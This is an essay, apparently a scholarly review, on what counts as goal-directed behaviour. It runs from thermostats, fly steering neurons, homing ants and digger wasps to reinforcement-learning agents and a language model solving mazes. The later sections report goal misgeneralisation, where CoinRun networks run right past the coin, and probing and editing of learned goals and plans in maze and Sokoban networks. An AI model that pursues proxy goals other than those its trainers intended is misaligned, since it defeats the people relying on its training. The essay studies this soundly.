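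But having something at stake is different from acting towards an end. Suppose a fragile thermostat has a circuit that fails permanently the first time the room ends out of range. It lasts indefinitely with the working policy and breaks at the first step with the reversed policy. If it is stuck on or off, it survives each step with probability 1/2, so its chance of lasting 20 steps is about one in a million. A room in range is now good for the device itself, regardless of its user. The device still fails the criteria because it doesn't rebuild its parts, but it is somewhat closer to having a norm of its own. Yet with the working policy, it responds to every reading exactly as the ordinary working thermostat does. Its fragility is relevant to whose goal the behaviour serves, but gives no further reason to think the behaviour is aimed at anything.

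A guide dog poses the opposite problem, because it plainly acts to reach the shop its owner chose, though getting there does little for the dog's own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept this because they allow an individual to internalise norms from outside. But they then need an account of internalising that applies to the dog but not to a thermostat whose owner has turned the dial.

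Barandiaran and Rama offer the beginnings of a standard based on habits. A habit maintains itself because each performance strengthens the structures that produce it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but a web of habits that depend on one another has its own conditions for survival, and these can supply norms that don't reduce to staying alive. A dog's training becomes part of such a web, whereas turning a thermostat's dial changes only one number. An artefact without a metabolism, such as a robot, might also meet this standard if each of its movements became easier with repetition and came to depend on others.

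They also set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour: the system must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust what it does or change its method when something interferes, and end the action appropriately, by registering success, persisting for the sake of the goal or giving up coherently. The thermostat set to 30 °C in a house that can reach only 22 °C meets the first requirement, but it has only one method and will keep the boiler on until somebody turns the dial down.

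## Goal signals in insect steering circuits

The thermostat set to 30 °C in a draughty house never reaches that temperature, but anyone can read the setting off its dial. If an animal's brain had something like a dial, observers would not have to infer the animal's goals from its behaviour. Nobody knows where to look in most brains, but in the fruit fly neuroscientists have found a group of cells whose activity seems to work like a dial for direction. This makes the fly the best available case for a criterion based on finding a goal inside the system.

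Many signals in a brain vary with behaviour, so the criterion needs a standard for which of them count. An internal signal is a good candidate for a goal if it meets three requirements:

- Someone who measures the signal can tell which outcome the system will act to bring about.
- Changing the signal changes the behaviour to match.
- The signal can change while the system's perceptions stay the same, and stay the same while they change.

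Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicle shows why a third requirement is needed, that a goal signal can vary independently of perception. The vehicle's sensor readings indicate where the lamp is, and altering them alters its turns, so they meet the first two requirements. But these readings are the vehicle's only perception, and none of its other signals can vary independently of them, so no signal in the vehicle meets the third.

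### Compass cells and goal cells

To hold a course, an insect has to know the difference between the direction it is facing and its goal direction. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes one way to get this difference, by encoding both directions in the same spatial terms and comparing them. How the fly encodes the direction it is facing is well known. Neurons called EPG cells form a ring near the middle of the brain, and one part of the ring is always the most active. This "bump" of activity moves around the ring like a compass needle as the fly turns.

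Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for a matching signal for the goal direction. They held each fly in place over a ball floating on air, facing a screen with a single blue bar. When the fly turned on the ball, the bar moved as a distant landmark such as the sun would. Warm, hungry flies often walk a long way at a constant angle to the bar, and different flies choose different angles.

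While a fly was walking like this, the experimenters suddenly moved the bar by 90°, as if they had turned the fly on the spot, and held it there for two seconds before letting the fly control it again. The EPG bump moved by about 90°, as a compass should. A second bump, in FC2 neurons, stayed where it was on average. The FC2 result comes from 17 trials on seven flies, and includes only trials in which the fly afterwards returned to its old heading. This selection is reasonable, since a fly that doesn't return may have changed its goal, but the result doesn't show what the FC2 neurons do on the other trials.

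The experimenters then moved the FC2 bump by aiming a laser alternately at two places about half the structure's width apart, in flies whose FC2 cells responded to the light. If the position of the bump specifies a direction, the flies should have switched between two nearly opposite headings. In 16 flies, the two headings differed by 166° on average, compared with the 173° predicted from the laser positions. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch headings in this way. Flies that were standing still when the laser came on took longer to reach the new heading or never reached it, so the signal seems to direct a fly that is already walking rather than make it walk.

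This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the laser changed the supposed goal without moving the bar, and the flies' behaviour changed by about the predicted amount.

### Calculating the turn

Signals from the two bumps combine in 24 neurons called PFL3 cells. Some of these cells send their output to the left side of the brain and the others to the right, and the fly turns towards the more active side. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* had suggested from the wiring alone that these cells direct turns towards a goal. When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated the cells' endings on one side, flies turned to that side in 92% of trials.

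*Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg et al., 2024) compares the circuit to a servomechanism, a device that keeps an angle at a target value. In the paper's model, the left and right PFL3 cells receive copies of the heading signal shifted by 67.5° in opposite directions, and both receive the same goal signal.

A simplified version is easy to calculate by hand. Let H be the heading and G the goal direction, both measured clockwise from north. Each cell has a preferred direction a, adds its two inputs and squares the total. For a cell on the right, the activity is

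[cos(a − H − 67.5°) + cos(a − G)]²

Averaging over cells with every preferred direction gives the activity of each side:

R = 1 + cos(H − G + 67.5°)

L = 1 + cos(H − G − 67.5°)

The turn command is the difference between them:

R − L = 2 sin 67.5° × sin(G − H) ≈ 1.85 × sin(G − H)

A positive command turns the fly right and a negative one turns it left.

| Heading | Goal | R | L | Turn command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
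| 30° | 90° | 1.99 | 0.39 | 1.60 (right) |
| 90° | 90° | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |
| 120° | 90° | 0.87 | 1.79 | −0.92 (left) |
| 270° | 90° | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 30° | 330° | 0.39 | 1.99 | −1.60 (left) |

A fly heading at 30° turns right if its goal is 90° and left if its goal is 330°, although its compass reading is the same in both cases. A reflex that depended only on the present heading would produce the same turn each time.

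The squaring is essential because if the cells only added their inputs, both sides would average zero at every heading and the fly would never turn. The firing rate of real PFL3 cells rises more and more steeply with their input, though it doesn't follow an exact square. Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted that curve to recordings and got a turn command of nearly the same shape. In recordings from the two sides, activity peaked about 70° to either side of the goal, close to the 67.5° in this calculation.

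In the fourth row, a fly facing exactly away from its goal gets no command to turn, a problem that engineers call false nulling. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies do turn quickly in this position. They traced this to another group, the PFL2 cells, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. Activating PFL2 cells made flies turn, often in an unpredictable direction, and made walking flies step backwards. The direction hardly matters, because after a small turn either way the PFL3 cells can take over the steering.

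Westeinde and colleagues inferred each fly's goal from the direction it had been walking and did not stimulate any goal cells. Their results therefore fit the idea that the fly compares its heading with a goal, but most of the evidence that the goal is a separate signal comes from the FC2 experiments.

### How a fly gets a goal and keeps it

Mussells Pires and colleagues also taught flies new directions. They blew air on a fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction in the virtual world, and the fly walked into the wind. They then turned the air off and moved the bar by 180°. Flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some did this for all six wind directions tested. When the EPG cells, which act as the fly's compass, were silenced, flies still walked upwind while the air was blowing but did not return to that direction afterwards. Watching a fly walk upwind therefore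 wouldn't show whether it was comparing its heading with a stored goal or just responding to the wind.

When roughly ten of the 24 PFL3 cells were silenced, flies found on average 0.55 to 1.33 fewer of the six directions than control flies did. This small effect is about what the experimenters' model predicts, since the remaining cells can still steer the fly towards many goals.

Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence using a more natural task in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*. Flies walked in the dark along one edge of a virtual corridor of vinegar odour, repeatedly leaving the corridor and coming back. Outside it, they could use the wind to sense which way they were facing, but not where the odour was. In one experiment, the corridor ran at 45° to the wind and vanished while the fly was outside. Flies kept walking for hundreds of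 millimetres in the direction that had previously brought them back to the corridor.

In six flies, the FC2 bump began to point towards the edge of the corridor several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing the FC2 cells made flies worse at returning. The laser experiment had shown that FC2 activity can set a fly's direction. The silencing result shows that flies also need this activity for at least one task they perform without a laser.

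Inside the odour, however, the FC2 bump followed the fly's current heading, so reading it as a goal would imply that the fly always wanted to go the way it was already going. The bump also sometimes drifted in the earlier experiments while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged, so Mussells Pires and colleagues suggest that the fly may store its goal elsewhere, perhaps in the strengths of connections to the FC2 cells. The signal therefore meets the first requirement, that someone can read the goal from it, only some of the time.

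Wherever flies store a goal direction, it can last for days. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, kept flies on the ball for a week or more, feeding them drops of sugar. Some kept a fairly consistent direction and ended up more than 150 metres from where they had started. The experimenters moved the bar by 90° every hour for 19 flies, and most of these flies corrected for most of the moves. Another 29 flies spent some nights without the bar. Their directions on the days before and after differed by 28.6° on average, compared with 23.9° when the bar stayed on all night. The average difference would have been about 90° if the flies had no memory of their direction.

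Individual flies sometimes headed in another direction for half a day or longer before returning to the old one. A behavioural score calculated over such a period could miss the goal. Nobody yet knows how the fly stores a direction for so long. One possibility that Weisman and colleagues mention is that an accident of brain development makes the fly favour one direction for life, which would mean that its long-term goal is fixed.

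### What the fly has that a thermostat lacks

An ordinary thermostat with a dial meets all three requirements. Anyone can read the dial, turning it changes what the heater does, and its setting can change independently of the room's temperature. The thermostat in the worked example has no dial. It receives readings already sorted into cold and warm, and changing its goal would require rewiring it. By this criterion, adding a dial is enough to give a thermostat an internal goal.

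A thermostat may seem to qualify too easily by having a dial, but the long tray whose tilt is set by a screw is a worse problem, because the screw meets the requirements in much the same way. The tray has no signal for the marble's current position, so there is nothing to compare with the screw's setting. Okasha requires such a comparison, which excludes the tray but still admits the thermostat and the fly.

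Unlike the thermostat, whose dial somebody has to turn, the fly acquires directions from its own experience and varies how strongly it pursues them. Westeinde and colleagues saw flies correct some jumps of the scene and ignore others, and found that the PFL cells responded less to the ignored jumps when the fly had been wandering. They suggest that the brain scales the inputs to these cells, so that a fly can keep a goal without acting on it much. According to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, goal-directed signals also combine with signals from smell and temperature in a neuron that carries steering commands out of the brain.

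But an engineer could add both features to a thermostat by having it record the temperature whenever somebody sat down in the room, use that as its set point, and allow larger errors when electricity was expensive. This thermostat would be more like the fly, but it is hard to see why it would have a goal if the version with a dial did not. The fly's advantage over the thermostat seems to be in how it gets and manages its goals.

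A direction is also a rather limited goal. Siliciano and colleagues describe the odour as a signpost that helps the fly reach its source, so the direction is probably a means to food. Spoiling the food, as in the devaluation experiments on bees and crickets, might show whether the FC2 bump stops pointing back to the odour when the fly no longer wants the food.

### Ants that walk to where home would have been

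Ants, bees and some beetles find their way home by path integration. As *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* explains, the animal keeps a running total of its movements, which gives the distance and direction back to its starting point (its home vector). If an ant walks 6 metres east and then 8 metres north, its home vector is 6 metres west and 8 metres south, a straight-line distance of 10 metres.

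Suppose an experimenter now carries the ant 5 metres east. The ant takes no steps while being carried, so its home vector doesn't change. It will run 6 metres west and 8 metres south and arrive 5 metres east of its nest.

*A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks* reports an experiment on 27 beetles that had learned to fetch dung pellets from a feeder. When the experimenters moved a beetle and the feeder by 50 centimetres, the beetle ran parallel to its usual route home and then searched for its burrow. The centre of its search shifted by about nine-tenths of that distance.

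Other insects also use what they see. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, ants that had been moved 50 centimetres sideways first ran towards where the nest would have been if they had not been moved. After about half a metre, they curved towards the real nest. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* reports that desert ants take an intermediate direction when the home vector and the view indicate different directions.

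The moved beetle's path would suggest that its goal was an empty patch of ground. Its goal could instead be the burrow, and the beetle could be mistaken about where the burrow is. Or the beetle may only run until its home vector reaches zero. Moving the animal cannot show which explanation is correct, because all three predict the same run.

Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, put the nest and the home vector in conflict. Desert ants find their nest entrance by following the carbon dioxide it emits. The experimenters caught ants on their way home with 10 metres of their home vector left and released them half a metre downwind of their own nest. Over 90% ignored the nest and walked away along the vector. Of the ants that had already completed their home vector, 97% followed the carbon dioxide.

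The next experiment counts against the idea that the ant just runs its vector down to zero, although the result above looks like good evidence for it. An ant that runs off its vector without finding the nest searches in loops and builds up a new vector back to the centre of the search. Spehr and colleagues let ants search until this vector was also 10 metres long. When they put these ants beside their own nest, 70% followed the carbon dioxide inside. Vectors of the same length had opposite effects, depending on whether the ant was travelling or searching.

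The nest is therefore the better candidate for the goal. Ignoring carbon dioxide on the way home makes sense because other colonies' nests emit it too. When experimenters put searching ants beside a foreign nest, about a third went in, and the residents attacked them. Heat did not change the ants' behavior much. After two hours in the sun, which killed 14 ants, 76% of the survivors still walked away from their own nest.

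The home vector also differs from the fly's FC2 signal. In a thermostat, it would correspond to the gap between the temperature and the setting. The ant's equivalent of the setting is zero distance from home, which stays fixed for the whole journey, so the ant needs no separate signal for it. A bee flying out to a feeder does need one, because the feeder could be anywhere. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* describes bees that had to leave the hive through a tunnel pointing the wrong way. On emerging, both experienced foragers and new recruits immediately turned towards where the feeder should have been. These experiments do not locate the stored destination in the brain, so the evidence for it, though specific, is still behavioural.

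### The wasp that inspects its nest again

The best-known argument against goals in insects concerns a digger wasp, which paralyses a cricket as food for her young. The wasp drags the cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, inspects the burrow and comes out to fetch it. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, an experimenter moved the cricket 40 times and the wasp never took it straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name, for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent, and Dennett used the story for some 30 years.

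*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the 40 repeats to a single wasp that the French naturalist Henri Fabre described in 1879. Fabre also reported another colony of the same species in which wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham later found that a related wasp stopped going in first after its prey had been moved a few times. The book from which the engineer Dean Wooldridge seems to have taken the story included their result, but he left it out of the 1963 version that Hofstadter and Dennett quoted.

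The largest test that Keijzer describes is a 1985 study by Jane Brockmann, who moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different positions each:

| What the wasp did | Number of wasps |
|---|---|
| Repeated the visit all 15 times | 12 |
| Took the prey straight in from one of the positions | 10 |
| Gave up looking for the prey | 5 |
| Did not finish for other reasons | 4 |

The repetition is real but far from universal, and it may be useful. Walter Teschner, who studied other digger wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some of them go inside to turn round, then come out head first to grab the prey. To take the prey straight in, these wasps would have to learn a new way to turn. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

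Even a wasp that repeated the visit forever would be strongly goal-directed by the persistence criterion towards having the cricket at the entrance, because she brings it back there every time, wherever it has been put. She might lack a record that she has already checked the burrow. Breaking out of the loop is only weak evidence of goal-directedness, since a rule as simple as "skip the visit after five failures" would produce it.

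A less famous experiment on digger wasps provides a better candidate for an internal goal. Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once and visits each one without prey before bringing more caterpillars. They replaced a nest with a plaster one that they could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp adjusted how many she brought according to what she had found on her visit without prey, and the effect lasted for the rest of the day and into the next. She must have kept an internal record of what the nest needed while she was away hunting. Changing the contents after the visit would test whether that record, rather than anything she perceives on her return, controls how many caterpillars she brings.

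## Small reinforcement-learning policies

Researchers can read and change any number in a small neural network, so testing for internal goals should be easier there than in an insect. Nobody knows, for example, where a digger wasp's brain keeps its record of what a nest needs. However, these networks are minimal in a weaker sense than a thermostat is. One of them has 3.5 million parameters, and listing them all doesn't explain how it works.

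### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it on 100,000 levels, with a reward only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, they found that the networks still reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

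Nobody could have told from the training levels which goal the policy had learned, because "get the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all require the same moves there.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested a trained network on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The network got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the path of anything heading right. They think the small difference may come from the network's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the network kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

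As a better comparison, Langosco and colleagues used how often their network would have missed an invisible coin. The network missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin probably had some effect on its path.

They also distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall" by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the network reached the wall, it went through it. The actor, which chooses the moves, produced this behaviour. The critic, which predicts reward, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor and critic had learned to favour different things, neither of which was the coin.

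More varied training largely removes the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a network trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues used the agent-or-device test to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in new conditions but a goal still predicts its moves better than a device description does. To check the definition, they wrote rules for moving around a 20-by-20 grid and scored the resulting paths. As in the balloon trials, lower scores are better.

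| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Wandering at random from an unfamiliar start | 69 | 72 | 0.07 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

The test distinguishes an agent that goes to the wrong place from one that goes nowhere in particular, as the definition requires. But the experimenters wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the result doesn't show how well the test works on trained networks. The list of goals it tested for also included every accessible square. In CoinRun, the test could find "go right" only if someone had thought to add it to the list.

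### A network that tracks cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside another of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within five squares of the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

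Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be correct that often. A prediction based on three distances was correct 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after allowing for the walking distance.

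"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. The statistics alone don't require this conclusion. A steel ball on a slightly tilted table with a magnet underneath will roll to the magnet if released close to it, and otherwise to the low edge. The ball's starting distance from the magnet predicts where it will go, even though the ball has no goals.

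Evidence from inside the network is more informative. About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 channels, which are 16-by-16 grids of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with those the network produced for another maze, and checked whether its most probable move at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network's move mainly, but not only, by marking where the cheese is.

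Setting a single number out of 32,768 to a high value, as if there were cheese at that spot, often made the network go there and ignore the real cheese. But the network was hard to steer to places far from its usual route to the corner. Averaged over the squares of small mazes, the probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.65 with one edited channel and 0.70 with all 11. At those rates, the chance of walking straight to a square ten steps away is about 1% or 3%, respectively. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also respond to its location.

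Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal, but the channels could equally represent the network's perception of the cheese. Their activity normally follows the cheese's position on the screen, so editing it may have the same effect as adding cheese to the input image. A goal signal should be able to change while perception stays the same, as the FC2 signal did in flies, and nobody has shown this for the cheese channels.

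Some of their own results support the perceptual interpretation. When the copied numbers placed the cheese far from the corner, the network ignored this imaginary cheese, much as it often ignored real cheese there. In another experiment, subtracting the difference that the cheese makes to the network's activity made the network behave as if there were no cheese. Adding the same difference a second time did not make it seek cheese more strongly.

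The network probably approaches cheese because of how its later layers use the channels that mark the cheese's position. If someone could make it avoid cheese while those channels still marked the correct position, that would be better evidence that they had found the goal.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

Later research has found something more elaborate than a marker for a visible object. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

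Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves do. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries some of its activity over to the next move. They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these evaluations influence what it does.

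Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted moves usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When they made the network stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve a plan. On some boards, the network started on an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

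Next they tried to change the network's plans. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added patterns from the probes to the network's activity to mark the long route as planned and the short one as unused. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added patterns from untrained probes.

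| Layer edited | Player's route | Same, untrained probe | Box's route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with untrained probes varied greatly from probe to probe, but the trained probes were consistently better. Since the board stayed the same, this is good evidence that the network's moves depend on the plan.

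Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how a network of the same design plans. They didn't need probes, because individual channels already held the plan. For example, a high number at one square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

Of the 96 channels, 59 held parts of routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

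The network builds a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

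They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. The evidence that it searches is strong, but it is less clear that it contains a separate goal. Its plan can change while the board stays the same, and a comparable change has not been shown in the cheese channels. But the plan specifies a route, not the reason for taking it, and the targets on the board determine where the route ends. Nobody has found a setting that would make the network plan equally well to push boxes away from targets. Like the homing ant, it may not need one, since its task never changed.

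The network usually takes short routes because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. Its route channels don't record length. An observer would probably infer, mistakenly, that the network is trying to save steps, since it usually takes short routes and its training penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes.

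### Choices between unfamiliar objects

The CoinRun result raises the question of whether anyone could have predicted what the network would pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small networks to find coloured shapes in mazes. Each network learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in a maze, many of them in colours or shapes new to the network, and recorded which object the network reached first. They ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs.

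In these experiments, no network had ever had to choose between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score and assuming that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the network should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the network should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

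Consistent choices are weak evidence of a goal. A balance scale has no goal, but it always tips towards the heavier object, so scoring objects by weight predicts the result of every comparison.

A network's choices reflect its whole training history. Networks kept favouring features of their first object after learning to reach the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, networks came to favour it more strongly and developed a weaker preference for what was new in the second object. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce different preferences. Brown and Young also built a model with a few parameters that predicts a network's choices fairly accurately from its training history alone.

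Shape usually influenced these networks more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a network trained to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward didn't determine either preference, since a yellow line is both yellow and a line.

Such experiments might be unnecessary for a policy that people can read in full. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes such a policy, a decision tree in which a branching set of simple questions ends in a move. The policy learned to cross a grid where the goal and some lava were always in the same places. Reading the tree showed that the policy relied on those fixed positions, and it got stuck when the experimenters moved the goal or the lava. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition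 getting stuck is a failure of capability. The tree showed that the policy would fail, which is easier to show than what its goal was.

### Does training on sparse rewards produce goals?

Xu and Rivera proposed a more general detector in 2024. Their score requires counting how often a policy comes up, which is impractical for anything large, so they train a classifier to predict which of two ways of drawing random rewards produced the policy. If the classifier assigns probability p to one of the two ways, the score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

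In one version, the classifier distinguishes policies trained on sparse rewards, which are given in only a few situations, from policies trained on dense rewards, which are given in every situation. Xu and Rivera count the sparse-reward policies as more goal-directed. They reason that a system must look far ahead to earn a rare reward, and that a goal is simpler if it takes only a few rewards to specify.

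The thermostat example shows a limit of this label. Suppose only one of the four combinations of reading and action earns a random reward. If the reward for heating on a cold reading is positive, the best policies heat when it is cold and can take either action when it is warm. The other cases are symmetrical, so each of the four policies comes up a quarter of the time, just as it does with dense rewards. The working, reversed and stuck thermostats therefore all score 1. A fair reply is that a thermostat never has to look ahead.

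A classifier that sees only a policy cannot always tell whether a sparse or a dense reward produced it. Suppose an agent in a corridor is given either a sparse reward only at the right-hand end or a dense reward for every step to the right. The best policy is to go right in both cases, so the classifier cannot tell them apart. One that could do so by looking inside the network would be detecting its training history. Labelling networks by their type of reward would also miss what matters in CoinRun, where the reward was sparse but the network learned to run right.

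Xu and Rivera's own tests give further reasons for doubt. They trained policies to play a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Delivering the passenger is as clear a goal as any in these experiments, but the classifier put these policies firmly in the dense group. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on their random sparse rewards can collect the same reward repeatedly. In another test, they altered 70 to 80 of a taxi policy's 500 choices so that it got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera describe their taxi results as inconclusive.

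They also tried the idea on the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained one version to predict a single random token (a short piece of text) in each passage, and another to predict every token. A classifier that read the models' activity could usually tell them apart, even when the models were trained on a different set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. But all these models were learning to predict text, and the ones trained on fewer tokens had less to learn from, so the classifier may have detected how much the training had changed each model. Xu and Rivera raise a similar concern about their taxi experiments, that a classifier might measure the amount of training instead of goal-directedness.

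### Reading a task from raw weights

In response to this kind of classifier, Rajcic and Søgaard used probes to try to tell from small networks' weights which of two tasks each network had learned. Each task was to separate a different pair of clouds of random points. The probes failed, and non-linear ones did no better than linear ones. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, because many different sets of weights can achieve the same thing.

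A network's behavior can depend on how its weights combine. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The weights 2 and 3 give the same result as −2 and −3, while 2 and −3 give the opposite result. The output has the same sign as the input when the product ab is positive, which can't be determined from either weight alone. On a plot of a against b, no straight line separates the networks that preserve the sign from those that reverse it.

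However, the conclusion doesn't follow. If two networks sort some point differently, the difference must be somewhere in their weights, because nothing else determines what they do. Running both networks on that point would reveal it. If they sort every point alike, both can do both tasks, and the only difference left to detect is which data each was trained on. In either case, the experiment shows that inspecting raw weights is a poor way to tell the networks apart, but it provides little evidence about goals.

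Two successful studies, by Mini and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues, each closely examined one network's activity while it was playing, instead of training a probe to work across hundreds of networks. Taufeeque and colleagues also examined weights, but only after using activity to identify which channels mattered. They found the same planning mechanism in four other separately trained networks, so different networks can share a recognisable solution. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is still a good reason not to expect a probe made for one network to work unchanged on another.

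They also make an argument that better probing would not answer. A mouse might find cheese by learning to look for something yellow, without having any representation of cheese. The CoinRun network is a real example. It reliably got coins in the training levels, but the critic's values hardly depended on them. One can reply that the mouse's goal is then something yellow, and that an experimenter could confirm this by offering it a lemon.

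### A language model in a gridworld

The 2026 study by Arghal and colleagues used both behavioural tests and probes on a single system, GPT-OSS-20B. This model is far larger than the other networks here, but its mazes were just as simple, at 7 to 15 squares across. It received the whole maze as text and reasoned in words before each move.

Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance, but adding a useless key did. When a maze had two equally short routes, one with a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with a key in the maze, compared with 75.5% without one.

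Langosco and colleagues had seen similar behavior in a small network rewarded only for opening chests. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The network's training explains this habit, whereas Arghal and colleagues can only guess why the language model goes for keys.

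The probes recovered a map of the maze from the model's activity with about 75% accuracy before the model reasoned about its move, and about 60% afterwards. A linear probe was only 39% accurate, compared with 76% for a more flexible one, so the activity contains information about the map, but not in a simple form. The recovered positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but the probes often missed walls.

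On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of its failures come from an inaccurate map of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Checking wrong moves against the recovered map is the right kind of test, and it can't be done with a purely behavioural score.

The inference needs some caution, though. About 87% of the model's moves were correct in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the recovered map. If the model were working from exactly that map, the second figure should be higher. The probe probably introduced some of the map's errors. It would also help to know how often a randomly chosen move that is wrong in the real maze would be correct on the recovered map.

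Another set of probes tested whether the model's internal activity encoded plans. They predicted its next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity just before it reasoned and 66.5% from activity just after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. From activity before reasoning, they predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline because a path often continues in the same direction for several steps.

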